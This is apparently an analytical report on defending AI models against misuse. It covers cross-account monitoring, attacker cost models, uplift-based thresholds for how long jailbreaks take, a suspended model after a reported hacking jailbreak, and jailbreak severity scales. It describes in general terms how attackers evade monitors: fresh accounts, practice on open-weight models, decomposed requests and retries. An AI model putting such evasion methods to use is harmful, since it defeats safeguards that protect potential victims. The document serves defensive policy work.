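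A stateful defence takes a user's earlier requests into account. The version in the benchmark keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With a larger model as the judge, this raised the detection score from 0.71 to 0.86. False alarms still increased sharply when harmful requests made up only a small share of what a user sent. The defence also assumes that all of a person's requests come from one identifiable user, so a person who opens a new account starts with no record.

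In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) therefore built a monitor that compares different accounts. It groups similar requests from all users and passes the most suspicious groups to a language model for review. The team hid hacking campaigns, each spread over many accounts, among 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns and wrongly refused a request in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false alarm rate caught 55%. The advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic is very large, as it would be on a popular service.

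Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. Unexpectedly, it also caught ordinary jailbreakers, who reused variations of the same attack after switching accounts. Bans could therefore cost attackers much more. If each new account were banned after an average of ten attempts instead of 50 because its attacks resembled earlier ones, q would rise to 10% and the cost per success would rise from $1,050 to $5,050. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise a task can still complete part of it.

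Better monitoring can't fully make up for cheap accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. Its records look the same whether one attacker collected all the answers or several unrelated customers each wanted one of them. The paper proves that if attackers can also keep retrying, and harmless users ask for the same things in the same way, no monitor can reliably stop the attackers without refusing many of those users.

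Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one with no defence, on 91 programming tasks. A policy could wrongly refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kind of help, and 0.5% of other traffic. Every policy either broke these limits or failed to stop the attacks. *TwinGate* (2026) proposed a defence that doesn't need stable identities, but the version that Sun and colleagues tested stopped no attacks when it stayed within the limits. In a setting chosen to favour the defender, one method blocked every attack when attackers had a single attempt at each part, but 98.9% of attacks succeeded when attackers could retry once.

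The cost formula leads to a similar conclusion. If a new account costs $0.26, even a monitor that bans the user after every attempt raises the cost of a success to only $310. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs a reliable way to link accounts, a real cost for new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

### What monitoring costs other users

At the 1.47% rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in about 14,700 of them. Security staff and biologists would probably be affected most, since their ordinary questions resemble an attacker's. One policy in Sun and colleagues' test had exact information about the kind of help each request would provide. It stopped every attack, but only by refusing 22% of harmless requests for the same help.

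Bans do more damage than refusals. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. Only 3.5% of banned users appealed, so the number of mistaken bans could be much higher. If 11% of all bans were mistaken, the total would be 1.2 million, but that is probably too high because people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Some banned users will be theft victims whose accounts an attacker used. Kirk describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for AI use he had not authorised.

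Monitoring over time also requires the developer to store users' private conversations. If it keeps records for 30 days, someone who spreads 20 questions evenly over 60 days never has more than about ten on file. Keeping records for 60 days would reveal all 20, but would also double how much of everyone's conversation history a leak could expose or a government could demand. Photo ID checks add another sensitive record and shut out people who lack suitable documents or have a good reason to stay anonymous.

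A developer can limit these harms by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A suspicious pattern could lead to a short delay or a human review, with a ban only if the reviewer agrees. The developer could also reserve the strictest identity checks for the most dangerous capabilities, so that someone who wants help with an essay doesn't have to show a passport.

### Practice where nobody is watching

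Attackers can practise for an attack on a better-protected system by using an open-weight model, where nobody can ban them, or a competitor's poorly monitored model. Suppose the attacker in the first example could make 950 of the 1,000 attempts elsewhere at the same $0.05 each. Only the other 50 would risk a ban, so the attacker would lose one account on average and pay $100 per success instead of $1,050.

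Practice on one model doesn't always transfer well to another, as Ehghaghi and colleagues found when they moved prompts from a small model to a larger one. To measure how many bans practice prevents, an evaluator can let one group of testers practise on open-weight models first, have another start on the protected system, and compare how many times each group would have been banned.

Practice elsewhere also makes the developer underestimate attackers' search budgets. If an attacker made 950 attempts elsewhere and then succeeded after 50 against the developer's model, the developer's logs would record only the 50.

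## Set the threshold from evasion cost and estimated harm

A developer that knows how many hours it takes to get past a safeguard, including the time attackers lose to bans, still has to decide whether that is enough. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model converts those hours into uplift, meaning the harm an AI model adds beyond what attackers could do without it.

### What goes into the uplift model

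The calculation has seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Average damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | The distribution of time that attackers will spend | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t hours without the AI model | Expert judgement |
| p_unguarded(t) | Chance of success after t hours with an unguarded AI model | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
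| Q | Requests an attacker makes per hour to an unguarded AI model | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red team |

The time t covers the whole attempt, including any laboratory work or programming, so it is larger than the search budget for a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count something as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

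To measure E(r), testers work through a set of harmful requests that experts wrote to represent the route to harm. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. This gives one curve per tester, and the developer combines the curves and extends them to longer searches.

### The equations and a misprint

Expected damage per year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the damage per success and the average chance of success across attackers' time budgets. Without the AI model, that is:

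R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

With the guarded AI model, only the success curve changes:

R_guarded = a × D × ∫ p_guarded(t) f(t) dt

The added harm is the difference:

U = R_guarded − R_none

The published equation for R_none contains p_unguarded where p_none should be. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper defines p_none but never uses it. As printed, the equation implies that an unguarded AI model never adds harm and that a guarded one makes the world safer than having no AI model.

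The last equation gives the guarded curve:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker needs r/Q hours to make r requests to an unguarded AI model. With safeguards, getting the same answers takes E(r) hours longer and leads to the same chance of success. For example, someone who makes one request every ten hours has ten answers after 100 hours. If jailbreaking adds five hours per answer, the same ten answers take 150 hours.

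An attacker using a universal jailbreak spends nearly all the evasion time, E, before getting the first answer. E is therefore roughly a fixed number of hours, and p_guarded(t) = p_unguarded(t − E).

This equation leaves out attackers who don't have time to evade the safeguards but could still attempt the crime without AI. To include them, the developer can use the higher of p_unguarded(t − E) and p_none(t).

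### An example with 1,000 attempts a year

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a crime that does $1 million of damage when it succeeds. Of these people, 80% will spend 40 hours on it, 15% will spend 200 and 5% will spend 1,000. The table shows their chances of success. All the inputs are hypothetical.

| Time budget | Attempts per year | No AI model | Unguarded | Evasion takes 100 hours | Evasion takes 300 hours |
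|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 800 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 hours | 150 | 1% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 hours | 50 | 10% | 40% | 38% | 32% |
| Expected damage | 1,000 | $6.5 million | $51 million | $26.5 million | $17.5 million |
| Added harm | | | $44.5 million | $20 million | $11 million |

If evasion takes 100 hours, the 800 attackers with 40 hours can't use the AI model at all, which prevents $16 million of damage. Those with 200 hours have 100 left after the jailbreak, which gives them a 5% chance of success with the unguarded model. The most patient attackers still have 900 hours left, so the safeguard barely affects them.

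If evasion takes 300 hours, the attackers with 200 hours go back to working without AI, and their chance of success falls to 1%. The remaining $11 million comes entirely from the 50 most patient attackers, who still have 700 hours for the crime. The AI model stops helping them only when evasion takes 800 hours, because the 200 hours left would give them a 10% chance of success, the same as they would have without AI.

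With the misprinted equation, the 100-hour safeguard would give $26.5 million − $51 million, or −$24.5 million.

The example assumes that attackers know in advance how long evasion takes. If attackers with 200 hours spent all their time searching unsuccessfully for a jailbreak, they would have no time left for the crime, and the added harm with the 300-hour safeguard would be $9.5 million instead of $11 million.

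Sharing jailbreaks matters much more. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes minutes to copy, all 1,000 attackers can evade the safeguard with almost no effort. The added harm returns to about $44.5 million, whether the first search took 100 hours or 300.

An average evasion cost can also be misleading. If half of the attackers in each group can copy a jailbreak and the other half need 300 hours, the average is 150 hours. The added harm is about $28 million, compared with $20 million for a safeguard that always takes 100 hours to evade, even though the average is higher. The developer should therefore calculate the harm for each possible evasion cost and average the results.

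### Turn a limit on harm into a number of hours

A developer can also run the same calculation in reverse, choosing a limit on added harm and finding the evasion cost that meets it. The table shows the results for the example, with linear interpolation between the success rates given above.

| Limit on added harm per year | Evasion cost needed |
|---|---|
| $25 million | About 40 hours |
| $15 million | About 155 hours |
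| $10 million | About 345 hours |
| $5 million | About 575 hours |
| Zero | 800 hours |

Each further reduction is harder because the remaining attackers are the patient ones. Reducing the damage from successful attacks may be easier. Clymer and colleagues note that the same equations can account for measures such as better protection for critical infrastructure, which lower D or the chance of success. With the 100-hour safeguard, halving D would halve the added harm to $10 million, which is slightly better than tripling the evasion cost.

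A developer can defend the number with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer argues that the AI model could not push the risk above the limit in any other way and that the test requests represent what attackers would ask. It also argues that the testers are more capable than the average novice and have good reason to try hard. It hires contractors with proven skill, pays them large bonuses for beating the safeguards, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company.

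The evidence for the testers' skill is fairly concrete, but the example's only evidence for the claims about other routes to harm and representative requests is expert assessment.

### How much time the developer has to respond

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a safeguard suddenly failed. Attackers start at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears that makes the guarded AI model as useful as an unguarded one. Attackers in the middle of an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace.

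In the published run, risk rose quickly and then levelled off at a higher rate. It crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer gives itself one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, so it would have acted in time.

The three-month figure depends on the chosen inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts. If news of the jailbreak doubled that number in the example above, the added harm would rise to $89 million a year, twice the added harm from an unguarded AI model with the usual number of attackers.

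The delay is long because attempts are slow. In the worked example, someone with 40 hours can finish in one full-time week. Suppose the limit on added harm is $25 million a year and a jailbreak for the 100-hour safeguard becomes public. A week later, the 40-hour attackers alone would have raised the added harm from $20 million a year to at least $36 million, so a one-month response would come too late.

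That compares the limit with the current rate of harm, but a limit could instead apply to the total for the year. A month without any effective safeguard adds at most one-twelfth of the $24.5 million difference, or about $2 million, for a yearly total of $22 million. A limit on the yearly total would allow two such months but not three. A developer should therefore say whether its limit applies to the current rate or the yearly total.

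### Why the method suits fast attacks poorly

In the simulation, the developer has time to react because a novice trying to make a weapon needs weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open question. Some cyberattacks take only hours. Anthropic's account includes one such breach by the extortion group, and GPT-6.2 Astra got into AISI's simulated network in just over five hours.

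The safety case also assumes that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. Daily retraining could then block a new jailbreak after the attacker had received only a few useful answers. But an AI agent attacking a company's network may need hundreds of answers in an afternoon, and the attack could be over before the next retraining.

Damage per success is also hard to model. The equations treat attempts as independent, each with one chance to do damage, but a gang with a working jailbreak can attack one company after another until the developer blocks it.

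For attacks like these, it makes more sense to count how often a jailbreak becomes available and how much damage attackers can do before the developer closes it:

harm per year = openings per year × days to block × attacks per day × average damage per attack

Suppose a shared jailbreak appears six times a year, and three prepared groups can each use it to attack one victim a day, causing an average of $200,000 in harm per victim. The harm is $18 million a year if the developer takes five days to block each jailbreak and $3.6 million if it takes one. The developer therefore needs a threshold for its response time as well as one for evasion cost.

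If attackers could do unacceptable damage within hours, a one-day response is too slow, but the developer can limit who gets the capability. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it would initially offer the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers.

### What the current frameworks require

Developers publish frameworks that describe when a dangerous AI model needs stronger safeguards. The main ones are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. AISI's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation* (2025) is a five-step procedure that any developer can follow, and Clymer and colleagues based their example on it.

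| Framework | Which attackers | How much resistance | What evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For known chemical or biological weapons, individuals and small teams with basic technical training; for new ones, well-funded expert teams | Safeguards that are hard to get around reliably and for long | Tests, bug bounties and threat intelligence, with a Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | For known biological or chemical threats, novices with basic relevant training; for hacking, no single type | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, with an efficacy threshold for each safeguard | A Safeguards Report, which an internal advisory group reviews |
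| Google | Anyone who might misuse a dangerous capability | Enough to make the remaining risk "acceptable" | Threat modelling and tests, plus a safety case for the most dangerous capabilities |
| AISI's Principles | Whichever attacker the developer specifies in its safeguard requirement | Whatever that requirement demands | Tests of the safeguards, which the developer combines into a safety case |

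OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic describes a well-funded team as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. But neither Anthropic's table of thresholds nor Google's criteria for accepting risk specify how many hours a jailbreak should take to find. OpenAI requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but gives no value in its rules on whether safeguards are sufficient.

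Anthropic promises that its classifiers will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders could check this by having one red team attack both versions and comparing how many hours each takes to jailbreak. Anthropic also plans to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. However, its table has no row for hacking, the subject of many recent disputes about jailbreaks.

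The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company applies a standard that has no published number. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking abilities until it has specified good enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 Astra was approaching that level and OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

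On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and now considered the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release two days later, cites the company's jailbreak tests and stricter refusals for users it considers high risk. Neither post gives a minimum acceptable refusal rate, so a reader can't tell whether Astra's 91.5% was well above it or only just.

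### The choice of baseline

The uplift model compares a world with the AI model to a world without it. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers can cause $51 million of damage with or without the new model. By this measure, the new model adds no damage, even if it has no safeguards itself.

The companies treat this argument differently. Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

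Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk as well. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could leave less careful developers in the lead.

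Added harm measures what one company's decision changes today, but if every company uses the others' weak safeguards as its baseline, they can all pass while total harm stays at $51 million. A developer should therefore publish the added harm both with and without competitors' models in the baseline.

### Which guess matters most

The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling each input for the 100-hour safeguard, which adds $20 million in the original example. When the share of patient attackers changes, the share with 40 hours changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

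| Input | Added harm if halved | Added harm if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates with the AI model | $6.8 million | $46.5 million |
| Attempts per year | $10 million | $40 million |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $40 million |
| Share of attackers with 1,000 hours | $13 million | $34 million |
| Evasion cost | $24.3 million | $12.5 million |
| Success rates without AI | $23.3 million | $13.5 million |

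An error in the estimated chance of success with the AI model changes the estimated harm more than an error of the same size in any other guess. But a developer can study that chance by having volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task with an unguarded AI model. The number of attempts is probably the guess that matters most in practice, because it is much harder to measure. People who try and fail rarely tell anyone. If the guess of 1,000 attempts could be ten times too high or too low, the added harm could be anywhere from $2 million to $200 million.

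With a limit of $25 million, doubling any of the first four inputs would reverse the decision to release, but halving the evasion cost, which the red team measures, would not. In this example, the developer would learn more from better data on attackers than from a more precise estimate of search time. This changes if the true evasion cost could be below about 40 hours, or if attackers are likely to share a jailbreak.

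### The case for a numerical threshold

A numeric threshold makes it harder for a company to change the standard after seeing the results. If the company has promised that finding a jailbreak will take at least 100 hours and its testers find one in 60, everyone can see that the safeguard failed. But if it has promised only that risk will be "acceptable", the executives who want to release the AI model can decide that 60 hours is acceptable.

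Numerical requirements also make small failures easier to spot. Anthropic (2026) reported in a review of its first year under the policy that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The delay did little harm, but nobody could have identified it if the policy had only required evaluations at reasonable intervals.

A developer that calls a risk acceptable without using numbers is still assuming something about how many people will attack and how long they will keep trying. If it writes those assumptions down, a criminologist or a security researcher can challenge them.

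Without a shared measure, companies may also mean different things by the same words. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge whether each developer's arguments are adequate.

### The case against it

The main objection is that the calculation can make guesses look like measurements. Clymer and colleagues describe their own uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having no model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues agree that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but say more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

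Shah and colleagues also give their red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may work much harder than the testers. This makes the test more cautious, but nobody knows how many hours of real attacker effort one hour of this testing represents. A 100-hour threshold could therefore represent very different amounts of attacker effort at two companies.

Cautious guesses can greatly inflate the estimate of harm, because their effects multiply. If an evaluator doubles the number of attempts, the damage per success and the share of patient attackers, the estimate for the 100-hour safeguard rises from $20 million to $136 million. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious may amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

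A developer can also commit to a number it can't measure. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold buffer to allow for models improving between evaluations. Anthropic later admitted that its evaluations in one area hadn't been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The current policy describes what a developer must argue but leaves the choice of tests open, since Anthropic says it can't yet specify them in advance.

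Expected harm can be the same for many small crimes and one unlikely disaster. An average of $20 million a year could mean 20 frauds that cost $1 million each, or a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that costs $200 billion. Most people would want stronger protection against the attack. The developer therefore needs a separate limit on the probability of catastrophic harm.

A company with a target of 100 hours has a reason to choose slow testers or difficult requests. An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the testers and requests instead.

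### Set a threshold that allows for the guesses

These objections are good reasons not to rely on a single estimate, but they also apply to standards stated in words. A company that doesn't know how many attackers to expect can't know whether its risk is "acceptable".

The developer can instead decide before testing which ranges are plausible for the inputs to its estimate, and publish them with its limit on added harm. It releases the AI model if the estimated harm stays below the limit across those ranges, and withholds it if the estimate is always above the limit. If the estimate is below the limit for some plausible inputs and above it for others, the developer can strengthen the safeguard or restrict the dangerous capability to customers it has vetted.

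In the example, a $25 million limit on estimated harm means the safeguard must take about 40 hours to evade if there are 1,000 attempts a year. If the developer thinks there could be as many as 2,000, the safeguard must take about 200 hours. With better evidence that the number is close to 1,000, the developer could therefore avoid having to make the safeguard five times as hard to evade.

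## Decide when a reported jailbreak calls for action

A safeguard that met its release threshold can still fail when someone finds a jailbreak the testers missed. The developer then has to decide whether to patch the model, restrict access or withdraw it. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about which of these steps to take with Claude Fable 5, and customers lost access to the model for 19 days.

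### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. The Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

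On June 12 the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. CNAS describes this as the first time the government had used these powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

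The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker who fails can try again. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A reworded version of the technique might do better, as rewording did after OpenAI repaired GPT-3.5.

### The arguments over the suspension

Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to CNAS, the administration cited a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. The government had good reason to worry about the model behind the safeguards, which by Anthropic's account finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On June 12 it was hard to know how much of that ability the jailbreak would unlock on harder targets. The government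 could also reverse a suspension within weeks, unlike a theft of data.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. In FAR.AI's July test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Fable's safeguards held, while those of two rival models that remained on sale were each broken for under $300. This makes the suspension look inconsistent. But a weak safeguard matters less on a model that can't do much for an attacker, so the government could reasonably hold Fable to a higher standard.

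Another limit of Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is that it covers only the flaws in the report. Those models could find the same flaws, but the technique might still unlock greater capability. A tester could measure this by trying the technique on a graded set of flaws. Suppose weaker models find 20 out of 50 and Mythos finds 45. If the jailbroken Fable finds 21, the technique has unlocked 4% of Mythos's advantage, and Anthropic is right to call it minor. If it finds 40, the technique has unlocked 80%, even if the first few examples looked ordinary.

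Few outsiders have seen the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, talked on a podcast about reviewing parts of the report. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions her in connection with Anthropic's view that the technique involved only routine defensive work, but does not give her own verdict.

People who thought Anthropic had oversold its safeguards could cite AISI's results. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Three days after launch, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's technique unblocked too few kinds of request to count as universal, but a customer who read only Anthropic's statement would probably think the safeguards were stronger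 than they were. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, also claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards.

Resilient Cyber also cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If the proof is right, a government that recalled every model with a jailbreak would have to recall them all. But the proof covers safeguards that take ten years to beat as well as those that take ten minutes, so it doesn't establish how long an attacker would have to search.

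### How the severity scale works

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which is meant to settle such disputes by grading jailbreaks. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 requires expert-level answers, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
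- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker has it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

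The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is 0, the assessor records CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise the assessor can raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes worse when combined with others, or has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

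*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many hacking tasks as CJS-4, and a technique that produces a textbook example of SQL injection, an old way of attacking websites, as CJS-0.

Harm usually depends on several factors multiplied together, and adding scores can reflect this if each point multiplies the danger by a fixed amount. If each point represents a threefold increase, for example, a jailbreak that scores 2 on one axis and 3 on another is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ times as dangerous as one that scores 0 on both. A discoverability score of 0 doesn't cancel the other scores, which makes sense because the person who found the jailbreak can still use it.

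### Why the same jailbreak can change level

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs used. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same discovery today would give an attacker a capability gain of 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

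By the same reasoning, the Amazon technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic proposed the scale during its dispute with the government, which helps explain why the first axis reflects its argument against the suspension. The axis is still sound, because a jailbreak benefits an attacker only to the extent that it improves on their best alternative.

Developers should therefore date each rating. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier on hacking, so a jailbreak with a high capability gain in June could add little by December. The rating could also rise if the old technique works on a stronger new model. A developer should rescore every unblocked jailbreak whenever it or a competitor releases a major model.

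### What the axes measure about attackers

The axes correspond fairly closely to the factors that determine whether an attacker will bother with a jailbreak. CNAS proposed a different four-axis scale shortly before Anthropic published its own. The table shows where the two overlap.

| CJS axis | Role in the attacker's decision | Closest axis in CNAS's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Payoff above the outside option | Unlocks: how dangerous the unblocked content is |
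| Breadth | How many tasks a single search pays for | Universality: one prompt, one field or several |
| Ease of weaponization | Cost of using the jailbreak after obtaining it | Depth, in part: whether it works in one exchange, a conversation or a long automated task |
| Discoverability | Cost of finding or copying it, and so how far it spreads | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

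A jailbreak's depth, meaning how many steps it keeps working for, deserves a separate axis. A jailbreak that works for one answer may be enough for someone who needs a fact, but an attacker who wants an AI agent to break into a network needs one that keeps working for hundreds of steps. Under CJS, an assessor would have to account for depth when scoring ease of weaponization.

Neither scale measures how many people want what the jailbreak unlocks, so two jailbreaks could get the same score even if 20 people have a use for one and 20,000 for the other. The scales also leave out how long the developer will take to block the technique. Fraud without malware is outside the scope of Anthropic's cyber classifiers, so CJS isn't designed for most of what the petty fraudster does.

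Two jailbreaks with the same total score can need different responses. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A secret technique that gives experts powerful help might score 4, 3, 2 and 0, while a public prompt that gives beginners modest help might score 1, 2, 3 and 3. Both add up to 9. The developer should search its logs for anyone already using the secret technique, but should block the public prompt before more people copy it. A report should therefore give all four scores as well as the level.

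Scoring a confidential jailbreak 0 for discoverability also assumes that nobody else has found it and that it won't leak the way the PHP flaws did. If the technique scores high on the other three axes, the developer should work out what the level would be if it became public, and have a repair ready.

### How 0DIN scores a jailbreak

0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, uses a formula instead of an assessor's judgement. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

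score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of AI companies whose models the technique breaks, and BM is the share of individual models it breaks. RT is the share of test subjects it works on, and FD is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 when it breaks seven out of ten models, from three out of five companies, works on two out of three subjects, and produces answers of 80% quality.

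0DIN measures quality with standard tests, which cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copyrighted text. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes an expansion to seven scoring attributes, including one for genetic manipulation. Because the formula and tests are fixed, two people who score the same results should reach the same number, which is harder to achieve with CJS. 0DIN also counts the companies affected, which CJS has no axis for. If a technique works on every company's models, attackers can keep using it elsewhere after one company blocks it.

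But the formula doesn't include what the attacker could do without the jailbreak or how much effort the technique takes. A technique that makes every model from all five companies reproduce a copyrighted chapter with 90% accuracy, but works for nothing else, would score 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.27) = 6.7. A technique that fully unblocks every subject on the most dangerous model in the world, but works on no other model, would score about 6.5 in a test with five companies and 31 models. Anyone who fixed jailbreaks in order of score would fix the copyright jailbreak first.

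0DIN makes one rough adjustment for easy targets. It doesn't accept a technique that works only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it considers those models too prone to breaking their own content rules.

### Who should do the grading

Experience with software flaws shows that severity scores can mislead security teams. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired both CJS and 0DIN's framework, rates a flaw from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber points out that the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system is important. It cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision framework called SSVC.

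Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have the same problem. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can do far less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is identical. The AI developer often can't see which of these its customer has built, so the customer would need to adjust the score.

The newsletter also objects to AI companies maintaining the scale on which others judge them. It would prefer a body such as OWASP to maintain it. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes security standards and already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

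AI Frontiers similarly argues that companies have a reason to understate the severity of a successful attack when they grade it, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Its article, by Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, supports the CJS scale but proposes that an independent clearinghouse receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. FAR.AI tests models for many of these companies, and Gleave says they listen to its findings but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for repairs.

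Some reports never reach a grader. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, but researchers must first sign a confidentiality agreement. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Anthropic's newer programme, for Fable jailbreaks related to hacking, doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no such agreement and lets them tell other companies what they find.

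The industry has continued to work on a common scale since July. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating in November, covering capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a shared scale could reduce inconsistency between companies but wouldn't make the grading independent.

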